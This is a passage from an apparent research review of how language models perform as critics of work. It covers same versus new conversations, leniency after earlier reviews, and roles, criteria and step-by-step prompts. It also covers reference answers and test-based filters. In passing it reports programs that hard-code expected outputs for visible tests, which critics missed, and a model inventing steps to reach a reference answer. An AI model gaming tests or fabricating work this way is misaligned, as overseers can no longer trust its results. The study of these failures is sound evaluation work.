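A second review in the same conversation scored lower than the first, and clearly lower than a review in a new conversation (p = 0.004, meaning that a gap this large would rarely arise by chance). But the review in a new conversation scored only slightly higher than a single review in the original one, 28.6% against 27.1%, and that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.26). Its lead over a review in a new conversation with instructions was also uncertain (p = 0.057).

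The comparison between reviewers that each looked only once best isolates the effect of a new conversation, and it showed no clear difference. When the reviewer in the old conversation looked a second time, it could see its own first review as well as the history. That earlier review may have lowered its score by leading it to repeat its findings or search for something to add. Tang and colleagues saw a similar decline when they repeatedly asked critics to reconsider within one conversation. Three of their six models got steadily worse from round to round.

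Song's result is also less stable than it appears from the averages. The work-only reviews in a new conversation had F1 scores of 37.2%, 25.0% and 23.7% in the three runs, and had the highest score only in the first. The single same-conversation review has two runs because Song excluded the third. Most of the findings recorded for that run appear word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song could not confirm that they were the model's unedited output. If Song had included the run, the new conversation's lead over all three alternatives would have been significant.

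Language also complicates the comparison. The work was in Korean, and the reviewers answered in Korean in the old conversation but in English in the new ones. The model may reason better in English, which would favour the new conversations. But the program compared the reviews with a Korean answer key, so it may have missed some matches in the English ones.

If a model has misunderstood the task, a reviewer who reads the conversation history may accept the misunderstanding. This should be the strongest reason for a new conversation, but the planted errors also leave it out, because no such misunderstanding produced them. Song's experiment may therefore underestimate the benefit for mistakes that the model makes itself, though the results don't show by how much.

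Reviewing work in a new conversation at least uses fewer tokens. Song estimates that the finished work and the request come to about 5,000 tokens, compared with more than 50,000 for a typical conversation in which a model produces such work. The data support starting a new conversation for a second review, though a single review may be as good in the original conversation as in a new one.

Reviews in new sessions can still miss many errors. Song had new sessions review the paper itself, and these reviews found 15 errors in one round and 10 in the next, including invented names in the reference list. But the first published version still contained the claim that the new conversation had ranked first in all three runs, which the paper's own data contradicted.

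### What the critic did earlier in the conversation

A critic that reviews many items in one conversation has its earlier reviews in context, even if it produced none of the work. Automated systems often run critics this way, and sometimes they have the critic repair each faulty item before reviewing the next. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, tested whether one completed review and repair changes how a model judges the next item.

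The researchers used step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems in which human annotators had found every step correct, so any reported error was a false alarm. Three open-weight models judged 465 of these solutions, eight times each. The repetition let the researchers detect small changes in how often a model objected, even if its usual verdict stayed the same. In some conversations, the solution came after an exchange in which the model had reviewed work on a different problem and then repaired it, or had nothing to repair. The request that followed was the same, character for character, with or without the earlier exchange. The researchers ran the whole experiment with five wordings of this request.

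Any earlier exchange might change the next verdict, so the researchers also tried an exchange of the same length about something other than reviewing. Compared with that, the review and repair lowered false alarms for every model under every wording, 15 combinations in all, by between 2.8 and 11.5 percentage points. Further controls took the earlier exchange apart. In one, the model restated its review instead of repairing anything. In another, the earlier problem had a real error, which the model was supposed to find and repair. The table shows the changes in the false-alarm rate, in percentage points, under the wording that the researchers had chosen in advance:

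| Comparison | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Ministral-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated exchange, against no exchange | +1.6 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Review and repair, against unrelated exchange | −4.0 | −3.6 | −8.8 |
| Review and restatement, against unrelated exchange | −3.0 | −0.9 | −3.0 |
| Review and repair, against review and restatement | −1.3 | −2.4 | −3.1 |
| Review and repair of a faulty solution, against a correct one | −0.5 | −3.8 | −5.6 |

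With no earlier conversation, the three models had false-alarm rates of 18.5%, 23.2% and 69.1%. The first row of the table shows that having an earlier conversation did not make them more lenient. The review alone and the repair after it each contributed. Under a strict statistical test corrected for multiple comparisons, the review with a restatement had a clear effect in 12 of the 15 combinations, and the repair did in 10.

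The four versions of the conversation differed in whether they presented the earlier review as the model's own or another model's, and in whose message contained it. Results across the versions differed by less than a point on the two Qwen models and by up to 5.7 points on Ministral.

#### More lenient or more accurate

A drop in false alarms could mean that the critics had become better at recognising correct work. To find out, Mazaheri and Mazaheri gave them another 929 solutions that did contain an error. For Ministral, under the wording in the table, the published rates give:

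| | Faulty solutions rejected | Correct solutions rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier exchange | 96.9% | 69.1% | 1.37 | −1.18 |
| After a review and repair | 95.7% | 62.6% | 1.40 | −1.02 |

Critics became less inclined to object (a shift in the threshold, c) in all 15 combinations, clearly so in 13. Discrimination (d′) hardly changed, and no combination showed a clear change in it. But the experiment was only half as sensitive to changes in d′ as to changes in c, because the same random variation in the rates produces twice as much noise in d′. The estimated change in d′ was slightly positive in 13 of the 15 combinations, so a small improvement is possible.

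The more lenient threshold was probably an improvement for these models, because they had been objecting too readily. One of the researchers read 50 of Ministral's false alarms and judged that 41 were plainly wrong, eight applied a stricter standard that a reader could defend, and one pointed to a possible mistake in the answer key. In one of the 41, the model accepted the multiplication in a step but objected to how the step handled its units. The same shift would make a critic worse if it already misses many errors.

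Two findings limit how far we can generalise. The researchers first checked whether five models responded to instructions to be strict or lenient, and dropped two versions of Gemma that did not. On one of these, an earlier review and repair raised false alarms by 1.6 points. They also reran the main conditions on the Qwen models with reasoning switched on. With no earlier exchange, the false-alarm rates fell from 18.5% to 6.3% and from 23.2% to 5.9%, and adding the earlier review lowered them by only another 1.3 and 1.1 points. Reasoning made far more difference than the preceding conversation, though it used about 18 times as many output tokens.

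Announcing a repair has a different effect from having completed one. In a separate test, the researchers told Qwen3.6-27B that it would repair the solution immediately, either regardless of its verdict or only if it reported an error. The second version raised false alarms by about three points under every wording. This fits the results of Jin and Chen, whose fullest request asked for a fix only after a rejection, but here the two versions differ by one sentence and the critic answers in the same format.

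#### Drifting with the conversation

Leniency after a review that found an error is surprising because it seems to conflict with an earlier, larger study. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, had twelve models judge whether code was ready for use, a forum comment was appropriate, or a meal was a healthy choice. Each item came either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier judgements, of which 90%, 50% or 10% had been "no". Over 84,088 calls, the earlier judgements changed the share of "no" answers by about five percentage points on average. Temkit concludes that models shift towards the tone of the preceding messages, and that a negative history shifts them more than a positive one.

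On that account, a critic that has just reported an error should report more of them. Ministral reported fewer under all five wordings. The other two models' results are less informative, because Qwen3.6-27B ended 37 of its 50 "repairs" of faulty solutions by declaring the solution correct, so its history was hardly negative, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B showed a clear difference under only one wording. The faulty solutions also differed from the correct ones in content and difficulty, which might explain part of Ministral's result.

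The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the direction of Temkit's effect is unclear. Temkit defines the score as the change in the share of "no" answers after a mostly negative or a balanced history, and as the change in the share of "yes" answers after a mostly positive one. The average scores were −11.3 points after mostly negative histories, −10.1 after balanced ones and +5.3 after mostly positive ones. Taken literally, these scores mean that models answered "no" less often in the first two cases and "yes" more often in the third, so they became more approving in all three. Temkit instead interprets the negative scores as a shift towards "no".

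One of Temkit's follow-up experiments supports the literal reading. It measured how likely GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B were to begin their answer with "yes" when reviewing code. In both models, this probability rose after negative histories as well as positive ones. If the literal reading is right, both studies show that earlier reviewing makes a critic more lenient, and the critic does not drift towards the tone of the conversation.

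Some of Temkit's other results do not depend on the direction. The most common verdict on an item changed in 15.3% of the comparisons between a new conversation and one with a history. Five earlier judgements had about the same effect as fifty, so restarting the conversation after every twenty items would not avoid the problem. The effect was about twice as large for items on which the model's verdict varied even in new conversations. These are the borderline cases that people most want reviewed carefully. Temkit recommends a new conversation for every item.

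Developers who have to review many items in one conversation to limit cost can at least test the effect. They can place a few items with known answers early and late in the sequence, have the model judge the same items in new conversations, and compare the hit rates and false-alarm rates.

### Models trained to check their work

Tsui traces the blind spot to models' training examples. Developers usually teach a model to answer questions by showing it polished answers, which contain few mistakes and hardly any corrections. In five widely used collections, the typical example contained none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

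To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections in them. More than 98% were not about mathematics, but the blind spot on mathematical items shrank anyway:

| Items | Corrected in the user's message | Corrected in the model's reply | Blind spot | Blind spot before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 67.8% | 61.9% | 9% | 83% |
| School arithmetic | 55.6% | 36.3% | 35% | 97% |
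| Real errors by models | 29.5% | 23.2% | 21% | 89% |

Since the examples taught the model little mathematics, it must have learned a general habit of reconsidering. Despite its small blind spot, the trained model was still a poor critic. It left most of the arithmetic errors and more than three quarters of the real errors in its own replies uncorrected. Its blind spot was small partly because it was also poor at correcting errors in the user's message.

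In this training, the model learned by imitating the examples, without any direct reward. Tsui then measured only whether it reached the right final answer, so the accuracy of its account of the error did not affect its score. The test contained no correct work, so it could not show whether the model had also learned to doubt right answers.

Kumar and colleagues' method has a similar gap, because it rewards only a better second answer. Shao and colleagues also rewarded the critique, which makes their method more relevant to someone who wants an explanation as well as a corrected answer. When a developer claims that a model has learned to check its work, readers should therefore ask what the training rewarded and whether anyone graded the critiques.

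Reasoning models also review their answers without being asked, but they seldom change them. *First Try Matters* (2025) split the models' long reasoning at the first candidate answer and treated everything after it as reflection. Over 90% of the reflections confirmed the answer the model already had. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where reflection would have been more useful.

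The 90% figure alone does not show that the models were poor at checking. Suppose a model's first answer is right on 92 problems out of 100. A perfect checker would confirm those 92 answers and change the other eight, while a checker that approved everything would confirm all 100, so both would confirm more than 90%. The two differ in the share of wrong first answers that reflection corrects.

R1 recovered from most planted errors, even though reflection rarely changes an answer. The planted errors were mostly simple slips, such as a misplaced decimal point or division in place of multiplication, and Silver and colleagues acknowledge that these errors may have been artificially easy to correct. The mistakes left in a model's first answer are the ones its reasoning has already failed to catch. A model that repairs planted slips may therefore still approve its own mistakes, so a test of self-critique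 needs to include some of those.

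## Giving the critic a role, criteria or steps

When people are disappointed with a critique, they often add instructions to the request. They may give the model a role, such as "you are a senior code reviewer", criteria for what counts as an error in this piece of work, or steps that set the order in which it checks things.

Many prompts combine a role, criteria and steps. The fullest request in Jin and Chen's experiment gave the model the role of a senior software engineer, told it to ignore indentation errors and missing type hints, and set the order of its answer. GPT-4o still rejected most of the correct HumanEval programs. We can't tell whether the role reduced or worsened this over-correction, because no two of the requests are known to differ only in the role.

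The same difficulty arises when a prompt works. Suppose adding a role, criteria and steps to a prompt lowers false alarms from 30 to 20 per 100 correct items. The criteria might have removed 15 false alarms while the role added 5 and the steps had no effect. The user would then get fewer false alarms without the role, but could not learn this by comparing only the full prompt with the original.

### Roles

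A model has learned from text by many kinds of writers, and giving it a role may lead it to imitate one kind. The role "senior code reviewer" could lead it to check a program's logic and apply a professional standard. A role is also quick to write, and the user doesn't have to know what errors to expect. But the model has to infer what the role implies, and senior reviewers differ in whether they object to every untidy line or only to wrong results.

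Most of the evidence on roles comes from tests of question answering. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) gave open-weight models from four families 2,410 multiple-choice questions in 26 subjects, with and without a role. They tried 162 roles, including occupations and family relationships. None did significantly better than no role, and some did worse. Roles that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than other roles. But telling a model that it was talking to a lawyer, for example, worked slightly better than telling it that it was a lawyer, which is hard to explain if the benefit comes from taking on an expert's identity.

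Zheng and colleagues also found that accuracy rose considerably when they picked the best role for each question after seeing the results, but the best of 162 attempts would look good even if the roles only added noise. When they tried to predict the best role in advance, their methods often did no better than picking at random.

*Principled Personas* (2025) reports that expert roles often helped or made no difference, and occasionally did harm. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a colour, frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models. A role prompt should therefore leave out the reviewer's name and biography.

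Any added sentence can slightly change a model's output, so a test also has to separate the effect of the role from the effect of its wording. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) compared 162 roles with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". Results varied more between roles than between paraphrases in all seven models and on all five datasets. Roles therefore have an effect beyond that of rewording, though a larger effect isn't necessarily an improvement.

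These results apply only indirectly to critics. A role like "strict examiner" seems most likely to change how readily a critic objects, which multiple-choice questions don't measure because the model has to pick one of the options. The role could double the number of correct solutions a model rejects without changing its accuracy on factual questions.

Studies of reviewer roles are more relevant to the question but measure other things. In *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), researchers tried prompt techniques with GPT-4o, first individually and then in combination, and preferred combining an instruction with a role. They showed the new reviews to people who had already received one review of their code. Several liked the format, and one called the new review "a lot more concise and really easy to read". A review can become more concise and readable without becoming more accurate.

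*TADDLE* (2026), a system for detecting deficient peer reviews, had models review papers in nine roles, three competent and six deficient. One deficient role, for example, was a reviewer who tended to misread trends in figures. People then labelled each review by its text, regardless of the role that produced it, because a model may resist a bad role or make mistakes in a good one. For the same reason, telling a model to be a careful reviewer does not guarantee a careful review.

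### Criteria

Criteria state the standard for judging an answer, which a role leaves implicit. The clearest evidence that criteria help comes from Park and colleagues, whose model grader caught far more omissions, without raising more false alarms, once its instructions defined each kind of error.

*iCodeReviewer* (2025) reports a similar result for security problems in code. The system sends each piece of code to specialised prompts with specific checks. When the researchers replaced these prompts with a general question about whether a security issue existed, recall fell from 62.7% to 43.3%, while precision stayed at about 75%. The share of problems located correctly fell from 47.6% to 37.9%.

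The specific checks raised recall by 19 points without lowering precision, so they probably helped the critic distinguish errors from correct work and did not just make it flag more. However, the experiment also replaced one broad question with several narrow ones, which may account for some of the gain.

Specialised reviewers often combine criteria with roles. In *Issue-Oriented Agent-Based Framework for Automated Review Comment Generation* (2025), five agents each write one type of code review comment: refactoring, bug fixes, testing, logging or documentation. A sixth, the critic, helps to identify which type is needed. The six agents produced comments of the right type more often than a single general agent did. But each specialist has its own identity, subject and attempt at a comment, so we can't tell from the result which of these mattered. The researchers traced 48% of the poor comments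 to missing knowledge of the project, such as its coding standards. A role can't supply that knowledge, and criteria can supply it only if the user knows it and writes it down.

Criteria can also define what counts as a valid objection. Jin and Chen suggest requiring a critic to cite the exact requirement the program violates and give an input on which it fails, to prevent objections based on unstated requirements or vague claims about the logic. They also suggest separating possible risks from confirmed violations. In the notebook example, a critic that had to quote the violated condition could not support the claim that the 25% discount covers delivery, because the problem states that delivery has no discount. Jin and Chen did not test these rules. A critic could still invent a failing input or misquote a requirement, but a false quotation is much easier to check than a claim that the logic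 is wrong.

A critic given a list of criteria may look only for what is on it. A user who names three kinds of error should therefore also ask the critic to report any other serious fault, and check how that request affects false alarms.

### Steps

A year before their larger study appeared, the same researchers tried to reduce false alarms by changing the order of the work. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, wrote a prompt with two phases:

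1. Read the requirement and list what the code has to do, including its inputs and outputs, special cases and any constraints.
2. Check the code against each item, mark the item as satisfied or not satisfied, and decide whether the code fulfils all the essential ones.

For the notebook problem, the list would include charging $5 for each of twelve notebooks, taking 25% off all of them, and adding $4 for delivery, which is not discounted. The critic would find that $12 is not 25% of $60. The corrected solution would pass every item. The list makes it harder for the critic to introduce a new requirement halfway through. But if the critic wrongly lists a discount on only the two notebooks beyond the tenth, it will check the solution against the wrong rule.

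Jin and Chen also tested a prompt they call behavioural comparison. The model first summarises what the program should do, then describes what the code actually does, and finally compares the two descriptions point by point. They ran both prompts on correct programs from the same three collections as in their later study. These are the false-alarm rates:

| Model | Request | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
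|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes or no only | 47.6% | 36.3% | 37.5% |
| | Two phases | 28.0% | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| | Behavioural comparison | 14.6% | 31.1% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes or no only | 40.9% | 33.5% | 27.5% |
| | Two phases | 32.3% | 30.9% | 17.5% |
| | Behavioural comparison | 26.2% | 37.5% | 15.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes or no only | 22.0% | 43.1% | 20.0% |
| | Two phases | 17.1% | 33.9% | 22.5% |
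| | Behavioural comparison | 22.0% | 37.3% | 17.5% |

The two-phase prompt lowered false alarms in seven of the nine comparisons. On HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected 46 correct programs, down from 78 with the yes-or-no request, an improvement of 19.6 percentage points. The paper's text reports an improvement of 61 points, but that is the difference from the request for a verdict, reasons and a fix. In the other two comparisons, false alarms rose by a single program for Claude on QuixBugs and by over 15 points, or nearly 80 programs, for GPT-4o on MBPP.

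The effect on missed errors is unknown because the experiment contained no buggy programs. A critic that approved everything would have had a false-alarm rate of zero. The word "essential" in the second phase could easily make a critic more lenient, since the critic can dismiss an unmet requirement as minor. Jin and Chen added buggy programs in their later study but did not retest the two-phase prompt. We therefore can't calculate d′ or tell whether the prompt made the models better at judging code or just less likely to reject it.

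The comparison also does not show why false alarms fell. The two-phase prompt has the model write an analysis before its verdict, whereas the original prompt allowed only a yes or a no. It also adds a criterion, that the model should judge only essential obligations. Simply asking the model to think before answering might have produced some of the same improvement.

Kamoi and colleagues tested steps on both faulty and correct work and found no consistent benefit. They told critics to read the task carefully, read the response carefully, check whether the response met every requirement and explain the result for each one, then choose a verdict. The rest of the prompt stayed the same. This table gives the change in recall, in percentage points, for four of the twelve critics when they reviewed GPT-4's responses:

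| Critic | Writing problems | Checking claims | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | +19.5 | −31.8 | −8.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | −47.1 | −25.0 | −32.2 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | −4.6 | +2.3 | +4.6 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | +31.0 | +19.3 | 0.0 |

With the responses from Llama 2 included, there were 72 combinations of critic and task. F1, which combines precision and recall, rose in 27 of them and fell in 44.

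This doesn't necessarily contradict the two-phase results. Kamoi and colleagues' original prompt already asked for an explanation before the verdict, so the steps added little beyond advice to read carefully. The two-phase prompt was compared with a much weaker baseline. The steps may also have made some critics more cautious about reporting errors in both experiments. In Kamoi and colleagues' tests, recall fell in 45 of the 72 combinations while precision rose in 43. If the two-phase prompt had the same effect, critics would raise fewer false alarms on correct programs but miss more bugs in faulty ones, and a test with only correct programs would show just the improvement. These changes in recall and precision are weak evidence, though, because many are small and the models were all from early 2024 or before.

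### Prompts with several stages

Some methods add whole stages to the process instead of a few lines to the prompt. *RTLC* (Morandi, 2026), short for "research, teach-to-learn, critique", does this to choose the better of two answers. Following a fixed instruction, the model studies the material, explains the topic to someone unfamiliar with it, looks for gaps in the explanation, and simplifies it. It does this ten times independently, making a choice each time. In a final step, the model is given the role of a critical researcher and compares the strengths and weaknesses of all ten attempts before making a final choice.

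Morandi tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on JudgeBench, a collection of difficult questions, each with two answers whose correctness others had checked. There were 350 pairs, all written by GPT-4o:

| Method | Right choices |
|---|---|
| Reply with a letter only | 64.6% |
| One attempt with the teaching steps | 74.0% |
| Majority vote of ten attempts | 77.7% |
| Critique of the ten attempts | 78.6% |

Guessing would give 50%. The model has to choose one answer from each pair, so it can't raise its score by objecting more or less often. If the model doesn't favor either position, d′ for a choice between two answers is √2 × z(accuracy). By this formula, d′ rose from about 0.53 to 1.12, so the model got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

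It is less clear how much of the gain came from the teaching steps themselves. The starting request allowed no written reasoning, and Morandi estimates that about three of the first 9.4 points came from changing the answer format. In a preliminary trial with only 50 pairs, the teaching steps beat three other prompts, including "let's think step by step" and a structured list of criteria, by 3 to 7 points, or about two to four pairs.

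The critique stage added even less, with only three more right choices than the majority vote. Morandi also reports that the two methods disagreed on 24 pairs, with the critique right on 18 and the vote on six. That would put the critique 12 pairs ahead, so the figures are inconsistent. Unreadable replies made up 1.4% of the critique's final answers, too few to explain the difference.

A longer procedure didn't always help. Morandi's teaching steps alone gave 74.0% accuracy, but accuracy was 70.4% when the prompt also asked for a self-critique within a single attempt. The full method also produces about 6,500 tokens for each pair, compared with about five for the simplest request.

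None of these scores measures the quality of an explanation, because a model can choose the right answer without finding the fault in the other one. The final critique lists weaknesses in each attempt, but nobody checked whether those weaknesses were real. Morandi recommends keeping the critiques as a record for important decisions, but someone would still have to check whether they were true.

The ten attempts also shared some mistakes. About a quarter of the 75 remaining errors involved pairs of programs in which one hard-coded the expected outputs for the visible tests. All ten attempts missed this, so the final critique could not be based on a better one.

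### Testing which part works

A user can find out which part of a prompt helps by testing the parts separately. These three requests add a role, criteria, or both to the same question about a school mathematics solution:

| Version | Request |
|---|---|
| Role only | You are an experienced mathematics examiner. Does this solution contain an error? If so, name the step and the cause. |
| Criteria only | A step is wrong if its arithmetic is wrong or if it departs from a condition stated in the problem. Ignore missing units, awkward wording and roundabout methods. Does this solution contain an error? If so, name the step and the cause. |
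| Both | You are an experienced mathematics examiner. A step is wrong if its arithmetic is wrong or if it departs from a condition stated in the problem. Ignore missing units, awkward wording and roundabout methods. Does this solution contain an error? If so, name the step and the cause. |

The test also needs the plain question, with neither addition. Suppose a model reviews 50 faulty and 50 correct solutions under all four versions, with these invented results:

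| Version | Faulty solutions rejected | Fault explained correctly | Correct solutions rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 36 | 24 | 12 | 1.26 | 0.06 |
| Role only | 42 | 27 | 18 | 1.32 | −0.31 |
| Criteria only | 41 | 34 | 9 | 1.78 | 0.00 |
| Both | 44 | 35 | 14 | 1.71 | −0.28 |

Compared with the plain question, the role alone catches six more errors but raises six more false alarms, so it mostly lowers the threshold for reporting an error. The criteria improve discrimination and produce ten more correct explanations. Adding the role to the criteria (the last two rows) brings three more hits, one more correct explanation and five more false alarms, so most users who already have good criteria would leave the role out. A tester who compared only "neither" with "both" would see a clear improvement and might credit the examiner role.

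With real results, the tester should check that such differences are larger than chance would produce. The tester should also replace the examiner role with several paraphrases of a neutral one, as Luz de Araujo and Roth did. If "you are a helpful assistant" changes the verdicts as much as "you are an experienced mathematics examiner", the examiner's stated expertise is probably not the cause.

To test the effect of steps, the tester could add "list the conditions in the problem, then check each step against them" to the version with criteria only. The version without steps should then tell the model to reason before answering, so that the model can work through the problem in both versions and only one prescribes the order.

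## Giving the critic context and outside evidence

Roles, criteria and steps change how a critic examines a piece of work, but the critic still has only the work and its own knowledge to go on. Supplied context adds facts from elsewhere. Here are six common kinds, roughly in order of how much of the checking they do for the critic. The examples come from the notebook solution that charges $52 instead of $49, treated in two rows as a program:

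| Context | Example | What it settles | What it leaves to the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full requirement | The discount covers every notebook but not delivery | What counts as an error | Everything else |
| Error message | The shop's till reports "total does not match" | That something failed, and where the failure surfaced | Tracing the failure back to its cause |
| Location of the error | The first error is in step 2 | The verdict and the location | The cause and the fix |
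| Source document | The shop's price list and discount rules | The facts that the work has to match | Finding the relevant rule and comparing it with the work |
| Reference answer | $49 | The verdict on the final answer | The faulty step and the cause |
| Result of running the work | The program returns $52 for 12 notebooks | What the work does with that input | The cause, and what happens with other inputs |

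The order is not strict. A step number may help more than a price list with thousands of entries, because the critic has to search the list first. The full requirement helps least with checking, but a critic without it has to guess what the work is for and may fault it for lacking something nobody wanted.

### Error messages and locations

Programmers often ask a model to explain an error message without including the program, which gives it little information to work from. In *Debugging Without Error Messages*, Salmon, Hammer and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research in which adding the program raised the share of perfect fixes from 11% to 79%. For their own study, they withheld the error message instead. They gave GPT-3.5 forty short student programs, each with a single error, and asked why the program failed and how to fix it.

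Three raters called an explanation useful if it identified the cause or at least gave general help, and misleading if it gave no clear direction or caused confusion. With a plain request, the model produced 2.4 useful explanations for every misleading one. The ratio was 3.3 when the request included an example of a good explanation and 2.5 after further training on 60 hand-written explanations, but differences this small could easily be due to chance. By majority rating, 28 of the 40 explanations from the plain request were useful (70%, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 82%).

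The program therefore seems to matter more than the message, at least when the program is short and has one fault. No version of the request included the message, so the study didn't measure how much it would have helped. A model may also ignore context it already has. Ten of the 120 explanations contained irrelevant remarks, and eight of those were about making the code work in Python 3, although the researchers had told the model that it was Python 2.

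An error message can also point to the wrong line. In *LLM-aided explanations of EDA synthesis errors*, Qiu, Tan and Pearce (2024) studied the tools that turn an engineer's written description of a circuit into a configuration for a chip. They wrote 21 faulty descriptions with mistakes typical of beginners. In one, a semicolon is missing at the end of line 45, but one of the tools, Vivado, reports a syntax error on line 46 and does not mention semicolons.

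Qiu and colleagues gave three OpenAI models the error message and the whole file. In half of the requests, they also repeated the line the tool had named. One of the researchers graded all 936 explanations. Explanations contained everything a user needed to understand and fix the error in 67% of cases without the repeated line and 75% with it.

Repeating a line takes almost no effort, but this gain may not carry over to other bugs. It amounts to 37 more good explanations out of 468, and 15 of those concern a single bug, for which the number rose from 7 to 22 out of 24. For three of the 21 bugs, the share of good explanations fell. Most of the 936 explanations came from repeated runs of GPT-3.5 on the same bugs, so they are not independent results.

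Someone who knows where the error is can give the critic much more help. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding errors and correcting them separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to five kinds of puzzle, and recorded the first faulty step in each solution that had one. Many of the mistakes were easy to see. For example, while sorting four words alphabetically, the model dropped "hypochlorite" from the list in the fourth step, although the word was back in its final answer.

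GPT-4, the best of the five models, correctly located the first mistake, or reported that there was none, in only 53% of cases. When the researchers told the models where the mistake was, corrections improved the results on all five kinds of puzzle and turned few right answers into wrong ones. Tyen and colleagues concluded that models failed to correct themselves because they could not find their mistakes. Like other successful corrections, these don't show that the models could explain the mistakes.

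### Reference solutions

A user who knows where the error is has already done much of the checking. Reference solutions are easier to obtain, since teachers and textbook writers produce them anyway. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested whether models could use one to find the first wrong step. They used 1,002 wrong solutions to school arithmetic problems and 2,077 to harder ones. These are the shares that four of their six models located exactly:

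| Model | School arithmetic: no reference | Reference | Corrected version | Harder problems: no reference | Reference | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9% | 62.4% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9% | 64.1% | 63.7% | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

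Choosing a step at random would be correct 18.3% of the time on the arithmetic problems and 9.5% on the harder ones. The reference helped most of the models, but they still missed more than a third of the errors in the arithmetic problems and about half or more in the harder ones.

A reference can be hard to use when it solves the problem in a different way. The reference for the notebook problem might be a single line, 12 × 5 × 0.75 + 4 = 49. This shows that $52 is wrong but has no step to compare with "60 ÷ 5 = $12". Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had each model use the reference to write a corrected version of the faulty solution, keeping its method and changing only what was necessary. In the notebook solution, step 2 would become "60 ÷ 4 = $15", and the first difference between the two versions would mark the error.

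But to write that version, the model has to fix the error before finding it. Qwen2.5-72B-Math often left the faulty step unchanged and invented later steps that led to the reference's answer, even on a problem it could solve from scratch. Across all the models and requests, a model's ability to solve a problem hardly predicted whether it would find the error in someone else's solution.

This test included only wrong solutions, so it could not measure false alarms, and it scored only whether the model located the error. For 2024 models, then, locating the error remained difficult even when a reference showed whether the solution was correct.

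When no reference exists, the critic can solve the problem itself and compare the work with its own answer. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this helped critics recognise wrong answers when their own answer was right, but made their judgement worse when it was wrong, because they used it as a reference and could mark down correct work. This method adds no outside information, so it suits only problems that the critic usually gets right.

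### Running the work

When a program runs, its output doesn't depend on the critic's opinion of it. Jin and Chen use this to catch false alarms. Their filter goes to work when a critic has rejected a program and proposed a fix:

1. Run the original program and the fixed one on the tests that come with the task.
2. Have GPT-4o write more tests from the task description, and run both programs on those as well.
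3. Compare the results and decide whether the rejection stands.

There are four main outcomes. The examples in this table imagine a program that calculates the price of an order of notebooks:

| Original | Fix | Example | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | The fix only rearranges correct code | Approve the original |
| Passes | Fails | The fix applies the discount to delivery too | Approve the original |
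| Fails | Passes | The original divides by five, and the fix divides by four | Keep the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | The original divides by five, and the fix discounts only two notebooks | Ask the critic again |

If both programs fail, the new tests may be stricter than the task requires, so the filter returns to the original tests. It then gives the critic the failed tests and prompts it for a new judgement, up to twice. If that doesn't resolve the matter, the rejection stands.

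Jin and Chen applied the filter to all five of their models under the request for a verdict, an explanation and a fix, which had produced so many false alarms. These are the averages, with the figures for missed errors calculated from the published rates:

| Programs | False alarms before | After | Missed errors before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
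| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

The filter helped the critics distinguish correct code from incorrect code, rather than only making them more lenient. On HumanEval, Llama 3.1 8B's false alarms fell from 82.3% to 27.4% while its missed errors rose only from 4.9% to 6.1%, which raises d′ from about 0.7 to 2.1. By contrast, changes to the request had mostly moved the threshold for reporting an error. The higher d′ describes the critic and the tests together, though, and the critic is no better without the tests.

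Small changes in missed errors may be noise. Gemini missed slightly fewer errors on HumanEval and MBPP, but the filter can't have caused this because it only turns rejections into approvals.

The filter also used the tests that come with each task, and many developers have no such tests. A correct program should pass them, so they alone would have overturned nearly every false alarm. The remaining false alarms probably came mostly from the tests that GPT-4o wrote, which could have wrong expected outputs or check for something the task doesn't require. A developer who already has good tests can run them without asking a critic for a verdict, but one who has none would depend on the generated tests, and the averages don't show how well the filter would work with those alone.

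Weak tests cause the opposite mistake. Suppose every test of the notebook program orders fewer than ten notebooks. The discount never applies, so a program that takes off 20% gives the same results as one that takes off 25%. The filter would classify the fix as unnecessary and accept the faulty program. Jin and Chen note that the tests in the QuixBugs collection are often shallow. On that collection, four of the five models each missed one more buggy program out of 40 after filtering, an increase of 2.5 percentage points.

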